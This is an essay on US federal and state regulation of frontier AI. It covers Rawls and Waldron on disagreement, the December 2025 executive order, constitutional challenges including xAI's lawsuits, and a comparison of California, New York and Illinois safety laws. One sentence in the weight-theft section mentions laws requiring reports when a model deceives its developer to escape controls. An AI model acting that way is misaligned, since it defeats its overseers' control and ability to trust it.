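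The best reply treats the whole United States as the society and the division of power as part of its structure. The test is then whether the whole arrangement, including its differing parts, gives every citizen what justice requires. Illinois and Indiana don't each have to be a just society on their own. This reply works well for essentials, which every citizen can claim against the system as a whole. It helps less with ordinary legislation, where the system could be just with either national or state rules.

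It also leaves out people in other countries, who would suffer from a global catastrophe but have no vote in Congress or any state legislature. Rawls intended to deal with relations between countries separately. He agreed with Kant that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or constantly troubled by civil wars between regions, and looked instead for principles to govern a confederation. This is close to Levy's worry about central power, but Rawls was concerned with world government, not the US federal government.

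### Disagreement about justice itself

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises a deeper objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Rawls explains why reasonable people disagree about religion and the good life, but he expects much more agreement on the basic principles of justice. Waldron sees no ground for this difference, because people disagree about justice just as sincerely and for the same kinds of reasons. They still need common decisions on many matters, and Waldron calls this combination of disagreement and need "the circumstances of politics". He argues that a decision's authority must therefore come from a fair procedure, and that majority voting is fair because it gives each person's opinion equal weight. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* also argues that free reasoning produces disagreement over most political questions, and that the few exceptions are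 highly abstract.

By 1997 Rawls had accepted part of this. In a 1998 letter he insists that *Political Liberalism* is about a family of liberal conceptions of justice, of which his own is only one. He says that citizens should not expect unanimity and must often settle disputes by voting. Waldron had complained in an earlier article that political liberalism leaves no room for new ideas of justice, and Rawls replies in a 1997 footnote that new conceptions may appear and old ones may fade. They still differ over basic rights, which Rawls wants a constitution to put beyond the reach of ordinary majorities and Waldron would rather leave to legislatures.

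If Waldron is right, the argument for a national minimum of protection becomes one more opinion to put to a vote. But his view does not settle whose vote should count, because the Illinois legislature and Congress both decide by majority. Choosing between them requires a prior rule about which group of people should decide, and in the United States that rule comes from the Constitution. Waldron's objection therefore makes the argument from the division of powers more important, but it leaves open whether Congress should use its power over AI.

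### Who gets left out of a consensus?

Critics also worry that talk of consensus excludes people. First Things' *Tyranny of Public Reason* reports the philosopher Michael Sandel's objection that if everyone followed Rawls's rules in the abortion debate, Catholics who believe that a fetus is a child could say so in church but not in a campaign or on the floor of Congress.

Rawls allows the religious argument in those places too, as long as the speaker later adds public reasons. He counts Cardinal Joseph Bernardin's case against abortion as an argument in public reason because it appealed to public peace, human rights and commonly accepted moral standards, though he does not judge whether it succeeds. Someone who thinks that building machine minds usurps God's role could similarly say so to a state legislature, then argue for a restriction on grounds of safety. The duty to add such grounds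 is weak if AI rules are ordinary legislation and stricter if they are constitutional essentials, so people who want to treat AI safety as fundamental also accept tighter limits on how they may argue for it.

An overlapping consensus includes only reasonable doctrines, and a politician could also misuse the word "reasonable" to dismiss people who want to halt AI development altogether, or people who want no AI rules at all. For Rawls, a doctrine is unreasonable if it denies others their equal liberties, not because few people share it or because it leads to an unusual policy. Congress may outvote a state whose residents want an unusually strict AI law, but it can't cite an overlapping consensus as proof that they are unreasonable.

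## Whether the Constitution already bars differing state rules

Congress can displace state AI laws by passing a statute, because the Constitution gives it power over interstate commerce and makes its valid laws supreme. It can also permit state laws that courts would otherwise strike down for burdening that commerce too heavily. It has done neither for frontier models. The Trump administration and Elon Musk's company xAI contend that some state AI laws are unlawful anyway, because they violate the Constitution or conflict with existing federal statutes. The president can bring such claims in court and pressure states in other ways, but judges must decide the claims separately for each law.

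### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his order against state AI laws, on December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate rejected the moratorium. The order lists three objections to state laws: they form a patchwork that is hardest on startups, they increasingly force ideological bias into AI models, and they sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders. It singles out only one law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

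The order relies first on litigation. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The attorney general set it up on January 9 in a memo to Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

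The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws, and several other steps depend on that list. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The three frontier laws were obvious candidates because they work mainly through disclosure.

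A state on the list would lose the part of its federal broadband grant meant for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider limiting their discretionary grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or promised not to enforce one while receiving the money. Within 90 days of the list's publication, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Regardless of the list, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

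By early December 2026, the order's results were uneven. Trump's advisers wrote the proposal for Congress that the order called for, which became the March recommendations. The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), but the department does not appear to have published it. Without a list, the broadband condition has no states to apply to and the FCC's 90 days have not begun. In July the administration made a proposal aimed at state AI laws over ideology (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The proposal named Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed.

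In April, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. In August, it filed a statement supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department created another AI task force in November, but that one coordinates the department's own criminal and civil enforcement on AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

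### Why the order does not displace state law

An executive order can displace state law only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. No statute gives him that power over state AI laws in general. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the journal's blog, explains that preemption normally requires Congress to act first, by overriding state law itself or authorizing an agency to do it. The Justice Department can sue a state, but it must show that the state's law violates more than the president's policy. In keeping with these limits, the order requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law" and withholds broadband money from states only as far as federal law permits.

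The FCC and FTC would have to base their authority on statutes that Congress wrote long before frontier models existed. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and it is hard to see how that covers a developer's tests for bioweapon risk. The theory behind the FTC's task is that a state ban on discriminatory results may force a company to make its model give false answers, and so deceive its customers. A court might doubt that a less accurate prediction about who will repay a loan is a deception at all. Even if the court accepted the theory for lending tools, it would not apply to SB 53, which requires developers to publish information about their safety practices but does not dictate a model's answers.

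The funding conditions could have more practical effect, but they face legal limits too. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, Congress must authorize a condition on federal money, the condition must relate to the purpose of the program, and it must be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting. In 2025 Cruz asked Congress to tie broadband money to state AI laws, and the Senate deleted his provision. Courts usually give little weight to proposals that Congress did not pass, but the deletion would make it harder for the administration to argue that Congress had already authorized such a condition. The threat of losing funds can still work before any court rules on it, because a governor who needs the money may prefer vetoing a bill to two years of litigation.

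### The dormant Commerce Clause

The administration's broadest constitutional argument is that differing state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. The Supreme Court has long held that the clause also restricts the states when Congress has not legislated, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

Judges first ask whether a state law discriminates against businesses from other states. If it does, they almost always strike it down. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a New Jersey law that barred most out-of-state waste from landfills that accepted local waste. Illinois would have a similar problem if it exempted Illinois developers from audits, or accepted only auditors with offices in Chicago.

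The frontier laws apply to companies based on their computing power and revenue, not their location. California's law probably burdens California companies most, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. New York and Illinois cannot make that argument as easily, but a law does not discriminate merely because most of the companies it affects are from out of state. In 1978, the Supreme Court let Maryland ban oil refiners from running gas stations, even though every refiner affected was from out of state.

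If a law treats everyone alike, judges apply a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would identify the fruit as Arizona's. The company already had a packing plant just across the border in California, and a new one would have cost about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the company because getting credit for the melons was too small a benefit to Arizona to justify that cost.

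The test would weigh the burden of a frontier AI law's safety frameworks, incident reports and audits against the benefit of a lower chance of mass death in the state. A developer could argue that this benefit is speculative, since nobody has shown that publishing a framework prevents disasters. The state could answer that even a slight reduction in such a large risk justifies a modest compliance burden. Judges have no good way to decide who is right, and because the burden must be *clearly* excessive, uncertainty favors the state.

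Companies have therefore also argued that a state may not, in effect, regulate the whole country. This argument succeeded in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a 1997 federal trial court decision. New York had restricted online sexual material that could reach minors. At the time, website publishers had no practical way to tell a reader in New York from one in Ohio, so they could obey New York only by changing what everybody saw. The court struck down the law for imposing New York's preferences on other states. An AI developer that offers one model nationwide could make a similar complaint.

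*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened that complaint. California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers said they couldn't limit their compliance to California, because the cuts from a single pig end up in many states. All nine justices still refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with large effects in other states.

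An AI developer could try to use the justices' disagreement about the *Pike* test. Three justices thought that judges can't weigh a moral benefit such as animal welfare against an economic cost. The other six accepted balancing in such cases, and five of the nine thought the producers had described a substantial burden, but the producers lost because no majority agreed on both points. A developer might do better, since courts are more used to weighing protection from physical harm than voters' moral objection to small pens. But this also helps the state, because courts have long treated public safety as one of the strongest reasons for a state law.

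### Tailoring a service and training a model

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that *Pataki* also rests on outdated facts. Online companies can now locate their users, verify identities and turn off a feature in a single state. According to the essay, the Supreme Court acknowledged this change in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring some pornography sites to check visitors' ages. *Paxton* was a free speech case, but the essay extends its reasoning to commerce. If a company can comply in one state without redesigning its product for the whole country, a burden that once looked clearly excessive may now be incidental. AI companies already adjust their products to the privacy laws of different countries.

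This argument is persuasive for a law on how chatbots treat teenagers in Colorado, but much less so for a law on training, which supporters of a single national rule call inherently interstate. A developer could filter a model's answers or display a warning only in Illinois, but it couldn't realistically train a separate model for the state. A state law on training methods would therefore affect the whole country, much as New York's law did for websites in 1997.

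As a constitutional argument, though, the point about training is hard to reconcile with *Ross*. The pork producers also said they couldn't separate California's supply from everyone else's, and they lost. A developer can choose not to offer its model in Illinois, just as a pork producer can choose not to sell in California. Losing Illinois would be expensive, but the Supreme Court did not treat the size of California's market as a reason to strike down its law.

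The frontier laws also require less of developers than this argument implies. They mostly require a developer to describe what it does and report what goes wrong, which it can do without changing how it trains its models. States would take a greater legal risk if they banned a training method or forbade a company to release a model anywhere until a state official approved it. *Ross* left room for challenges to laws that directly control dealings wholly outside the state, and either restriction would look more like such a law than like a rule on what a company may sell to Californians.

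No court appears to have applied any of these tests to a frontier safety law. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court largely left to Congress the policy question of whether it is fair for one state's rule to affect people elsewhere.

### Compelled disclosure and xAI v. Bonta

The First Amendment may threaten the frontier laws more than the Commerce Clause does, because it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts examine a disclosure law more or less closely depending on the kind of speech it compels. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and a rule that closely fits it, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny, which often applies to commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit. Courts are more lenient still when a law requires a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it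 sells.

The most important AI case on this question concerns AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law has applied since January 1, 2026, and has no exemption for small companies.

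xAI sued in December 2025. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. It argues that California is compelling it to speak about how it builds its Grok models, so strict scrutiny should apply. It also says that the law is too vague and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property. Even a partial account of its sources, in its view, could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which helps people compare AI systems and judge where their biases might come from. The state also says that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to publish.

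On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. His ruling was preliminary, rested on a limited record and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At the argument on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reported that the court had not ruled by November 28, and developers still have to publish the summaries.

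Sokhansanj (2026) calls the law "modest on its face" in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI on appeal could void other transparency laws, including ones that states have not yet passed. In a brief supporting California, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, argues that AI companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work, and that disclosure laws let people make informed choices as consumers and citizens.

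If California loses, the damage to SB 53 would depend on the court's reasons. A ruling based on trade secrets might do little damage, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. A ruling that statements about how a company builds its models are not commercial speech would be much worse, because it would subject the requirement to publish safety frameworks to strict scrutiny as well.

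Courts have reached different results in other recent cases. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and other disputed categories of content. New York has a similar law, and a federal judge there dismissed a challenge to it by Musk's company X on August 26, 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech law*). New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so its decision in xAI's case would not bind the federal courts that hear challenges to their frontier AI laws.

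In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit also temporarily blocked some of California's climate disclosure rules. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the state may make companies disclose greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but for now not their indirect emissions or the financial risks they face from climate change. A frontier developer's incident report resembles the emissions disclosures the court allowed, because it records something that happened inside the company. A safety framework is closer to the blocked climate risk report, because the developer has to assess dangers that may never materialize. That could make the framework, the central requirement in all three laws, the easiest part to challenge in court.

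States would have some advantages in defending a framework requirement. Preventing mass death is a stronger interest than helping customers compare chatbots, and the developer describes its own methods in a framework rather than repeating the state's opinion. But a framework is less obviously commercial speech than a summary of training data, because it concerns danger to the public, most of whom are not the developer's customers.

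The First Amendment also binds Congress, so a federal law that compelled the same disclosures as the state laws would raise the same problem. The FRONTIER Act would compel many of them. A sweeping victory for xAI could therefore leave Congress able to preempt state disclosure laws but unable to replace them with equivalent federal duties.

### Colorado's 2024 law and the federal challenge

Colorado's law has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it has drawn the administration's most direct legal attack. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems and the businesses that use them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions on matters such as loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions. Byte Back (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law to impose such a duty on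 both groups.

As in negligence law, a duty of reasonable care requires a company to take sensible precautions, but not to achieve perfect results. People can disagree about which precautions are sensible. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as treatment or effects that disfavor people because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. It made an exception for uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

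When Polis signed Colorado's bill, he expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition. Five other prominent Democrats in the state, including Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Michael Bennet, raised similar concerns, according to News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.

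xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, which rest on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The free speech claims were the most ambitious. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* explains that xAI treated its model's output as its own speech. To avoid liability it might have to retrain the model, and Colorado would then be changing what xAI says. The company also called the exception for diversity a form of viewpoint discrimination, because the state would punish some unequal results and permit others. On commerce, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports, xAI argued that Colorado was regulating companies outside the state.

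On April 24 the federal government asked to join the suit on xAI's side, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. He had little choice, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States enter any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies is of general public importance. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while excusing discrimination meant to advance diversity. Companies would have to track their results by race and sex and adjust the system when a gap appeared, which in the department's view pushes them to discriminate.

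Colorado could have replied that checking for unequal results is different from treating individuals unequally, and that a company can often fix unequal results by dropping a bad measure rather than by favoring a group. For example, if a hiring tool marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, and this excludes many mothers who could do the job well, the employer could stop using that measure for everyone. The exception for diversity was harder to defend because it appeared to permit some deliberate differences in treatment, but the court never had to rule on these arguments.

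The department's theory would be of little use against a frontier AI law such as SB 53, which does not require developers to consider anyone's race or sex. The executive order had listed interstate commerce first among the grounds for challenging state laws, but the department based its first major intervention against a state AI law on a claim about discrimination.

### The halt and the replacement law

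StateScoop reported that Weiser indicated he would not enforce the 2024 law when it took effect and asked for a pause while the state reexamined it. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreed halt on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) notes that the halt also rules out investigations.

The halt bars Weiser from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which the company had not yet made. It covers the 2024 law and any replacement the legislature passed in the same session, and its wording is not limited to violations by xAI. The company has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the law to make its request.

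Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, five weeks after xAI sued. It drops the broad duty to prevent discrimination and instead sets requirements that MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes as narrower and focused on transparency. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) summarizes the main requirements. Developers must give documentation to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses must tell consumers that they use the technology in important decisions and make further disclosures after a decision goes against someone. Consumers can also ask to see and correct inaccurate personal data.

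The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Weiser's office must adopt rules before then. The office published a draft on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Byte Back notes that the draft sets out what "meaningful human review" of an automated decision requires.

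xAI's suit remains open. As of November 16, 2026, the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on any constitutional claim. The latest entry, from October, concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI can amend its complaint to attack the new law, and the shift to transparency may make its compelled speech arguments more important than its objections to the old duty of care. The federal equal protection claim has lost much of its target. If the halt stays in place, Colorado's new law will take effect in January with nobody able to enforce it.

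xAI's Minnesota case has not produced an answer on the merits either. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools carries penalties of $500,000 per violation and took effect on August 1. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a judge refused on September 4 to block it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed before suing. The judge also saw no irreparable harm to the company, and did not discuss whether the law violated the First Amendment. xAI has appealed. Of its three suits, only the one over AB 2013 has produced a court's view of who is likely to win.

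### Correction or surrender?

Defenders of state experiments can point to Colorado as a state that passed an ambitious law, found it unworkable and replaced it. Much of the record supports them. Polis and Weiser had doubts about the law long before Trump's order, and the legislature had already delayed it once. The April halt expressly allowed for a replacement in the current session, so a rewrite was already in prospect less than three weeks after xAI sued. Colorado also continued to regulate AI, passing a chatbot law in the same session with protections for minors and procedures for responding to users at risk of suicide.

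The timing supports the reading that Colorado yielded to federal pressure. Trump's order had singled out Colorado's law and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with similar laws. xAI and the Justice Department then sued within about two weeks of each other, and Polis signed the rewrite 20 days after the department joined. The strongest evidence is that Colorado also promised not to enforce the replacement law, before the legislature had written it. A state that was only correcting a mistake had no need to make that promise.

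Most likely, Colorado already wanted to change the law, and the lawsuit gave the state more reason to change it and won xAI a longer reprieve than the legislature alone would have given. The approaching June 30 start date would have forced a decision in any case. It is harder to say how much the federal threat altered the new law's content, since business groups and Colorado's own officials had been asking for a narrower law.

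Federal pressure has been less effective where a state's leaders wanted to keep their law. California is still defending AB 2013 in court, and Minnesota is defending its ban against xAI and the Justice Department. Pritzker signed the Illinois audit requirement less than eight weeks after Polis signed the bill scaling back Colorado's law.

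## How much state safety laws differ and what the differences cost

Supporters of a single national rule often call state AI laws a patchwork. This can mean that the laws require different things, so a company has to run its business several ways at once, or only that the company has to deal with several governments. Complying with three states' laws costs much less if they all require the same thing.

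### The three statutes compared

New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions of terms such as catastrophic risk, frontier model and large frontier developer almost word for word. The table compares California's law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, and the final act of the Illinois General Assembly.

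| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one covering ten topics | Same ten topics, described "in detail" | Same ten topics, from January 1, 2028 |
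| Transparency report | With each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | Every year from January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
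| Ownership and contact filing | None | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Rulemaking power | Narrow: may recognize equivalent federal incident rules | Broad: may add reporting and publication duties | No general power |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
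| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties a year later |

A developer can obey all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point. Unlike the grower in the Supreme Court's avocado example, it never has to break one law to comply with another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three use "the same core regulatory template". But the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points to the 72-hour deadline and calls New York's law "another unique state standard".

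California and New York require frameworks that cover the same ten topics, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires a detailed account of how it "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states mandate identical frameworks, which is true of the topics but not of this wording. Bullock complained that xAI could satisfy California with a cursory framework, and New York's wording gives its officials a better argument for demanding more.

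Future differences are most likely to come from New York, because its new office can add duties by issuing rules. California's Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the main definitions in the state's law, and it must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards when it does.

California and Illinois have prevented patchworks of local rules within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power, so legislators who want Congress to let Illinois set its own rules have barred Chicago from doing the same.

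### Reporting a theft of model weights

Suppose a large developer offers a model in all three states in February 2027 and discovers that someone has stolen the model's weights. The thief can now run the model without the developer's safeguards. But if nobody has been hurt, none of the three laws requires an incident report, because each treats unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Read literally, the 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents.

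The developer would still have to follow its own framework, which must cover the security of unreleased weights, and could face a penalty if it did not. In California and Illinois, the company could not lawfully retaliate against an employee who manages such risks, reasonably believes its activities pose a catastrophic danger, and tells the attorney general. The RAISE Act does not prohibit such retaliation.

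Now suppose the thieves use the model to attack a hospital's computers, injuring patients. The developer learns of this at 9 a.m. on Friday, February 5. If the attack still threatens lives, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Saturday. By 9 a.m. on Monday, it must report to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, Illinois's emergency management agency and the Illinois attorney general. It has until February 20 to report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

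The three states ask for nearly the same information: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could therefore write one document for all three states, but would have to send it to four offices, and no state accepts a report to another state as a substitute.

A federal incident-reporting rule could bring developers closer to filing a single report. All three laws let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a federal system that also requires independent audits.

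Sending four reports takes little work compared with investigating the theft. The more serious problem is that the states may not learn of the theft until someone has been injured. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted theft of weights as a safety incident whenever the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". According to Willkie (2025), the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general and its homeland security division. New York gave up this early warning when it aligned its law with California's. All three laws still require a report when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured.

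### What nine frameworks have in common

A 2026 comparison by the think tank CSIS goes beyond the three enacted laws. It covers six state bills, including SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It also covers the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators.

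All nine require a developer to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of its models and take steps to reduce them. All but Anthropic's proposal also require measures to protect a model from theft or tampering. Illinois's enacted law sets a 72-hour deadline for most incident reports, not the 15 days that CSIS lists.

The frameworks differ more in which models they cover. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and European officials can designate smaller models too. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS inferred from this that California's framework requirement would reach only OpenAI and xAI. Epoch AI's list may have been incomplete, because developers often keep their computing totals private. Companies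 have also released stronger models since. Still, few companies have heavy duties under the state laws.

The state laws concern weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattacks, and loss of control. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Its deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some lesser harms. A company that has signed the code will keep doing much of this work whatever Congress does about the state laws, so preemption could save it less.

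Michigan's bill would differ most from other states' rules. It would cover some models that cost as little as $5 million in computing, if the developer had also spent more than $100 million on models over the previous year. It would require outside audits and let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. Massachusetts's bill follows California's closely, and CSIS expects Michigan's to move closer to California's as it advances. If Michigan's bill passed unchanged, it would support the complaint about a patchwork of state laws better than any law now in force.

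### From SB 1047 to a shared template

SB 1047 would have required far more of companies than any law the states later passed. It would have regulated outside auditors and operators of large computing clusters as well as developers. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and both they and cluster operators would have had to check who their customers were. CSIS reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

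When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also commissioned an expert report, which in June 2025 recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. SB 53 included transparency and whistleblower provisions. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The signed law still covers only the largest models, so it doesn't resolve Newsom's objection, though its text acknowledges that smaller companies' models may need further legislation.

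New York's bill changed even more. An early text published by the New York State Senate barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to hire an auditor every year and protect whistleblowers. The bill that passed in June 2025 kept the deployment ban. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Negotiators then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They removed the deployment ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

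Some changes made New York's bill stricter for developers. The final text lowers the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to California's figure of more than 50. It also adds an office with rulemaking power, funded by the companies it oversees, and regular reports on the risks of models that developers use internally.

Illinois took most of its definitions and framework duties from California, and its penalty scale and ownership filings from New York. It also enacted an audit requirement that had failed in New York. The clause repeats much of the early RAISE text almost word for word, including the requirement for the lead auditor's signature.

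### Learning or lobbying?

The bills lost their most contested provisions as they advanced. CSIS interprets this as states testing ideas and keeping the ones that survived scrutiny, and also says industry opposition shaped the results.

Legislators could not have learned from how earlier laws worked, because hardly any were in force. SB 1047 never took effect. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Pritzker signed SB 315 when SB 53 was six months old, and California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. States learned from expert advice, each other's drafts and finding out what could pass, which is useful but weaker than the learning from results that Brandeis had in mind.

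Some changes do seem to reflect learning by legislators. New York's bill at one point covered models made by distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's output. CSIS thinks legislators dropped this because developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models. Lobbying explains other changes better. CSIS describes fierce opposition to New York's audit requirement. It considers whistleblower protection cheap and highly effective and calls its removal from the RAISE Act a missed opportunity, so evidence probably wasn't the reason for removing it.

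Supporters of regulation lobbied too. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, names Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the groups behind the bill. CSIS found that many of the same organizations, companies and experts were involved in several of the nine frameworks, which helps explain why the frameworks are so alike.

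State leaders also wanted the laws to match. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called his state's law a blueprint for others. Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker's signature furthered a state-led push for a national framework. This coordination weakens both the complaint about a patchwork and the claim that the states are laboratories, since three states with nearly the same law are mostly running one experiment. The main exception is Illinois's audits, which are also the largest departure from uniformity.

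### What the differences are likely to cost

No developer has yet had to comply with two of the three laws at once, so any figure for the cost of their differences is a forecast that depends on what the forecaster counts. CSIS compares the laws' requirements but does not estimate their cost.

An estimate of what a national law would save needs to separate the costs of work the state laws share from the costs each state adds. Let *F* be the yearly cost of the shared work, such as assessing risks and writing the framework, and let *s* be the cost of adapting and filing the results in one state. If *n* states have matching laws, a developer pays *F* + *ns*. A national law with the same duties would cost *F* + *s*, saving (*n* − 1)*s*. If each state instead required a wholly separate safety program, the developer would pay *n*(*F* + *s*), and a national law would save far more, (*n* − 1)(*F*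 + *s*).

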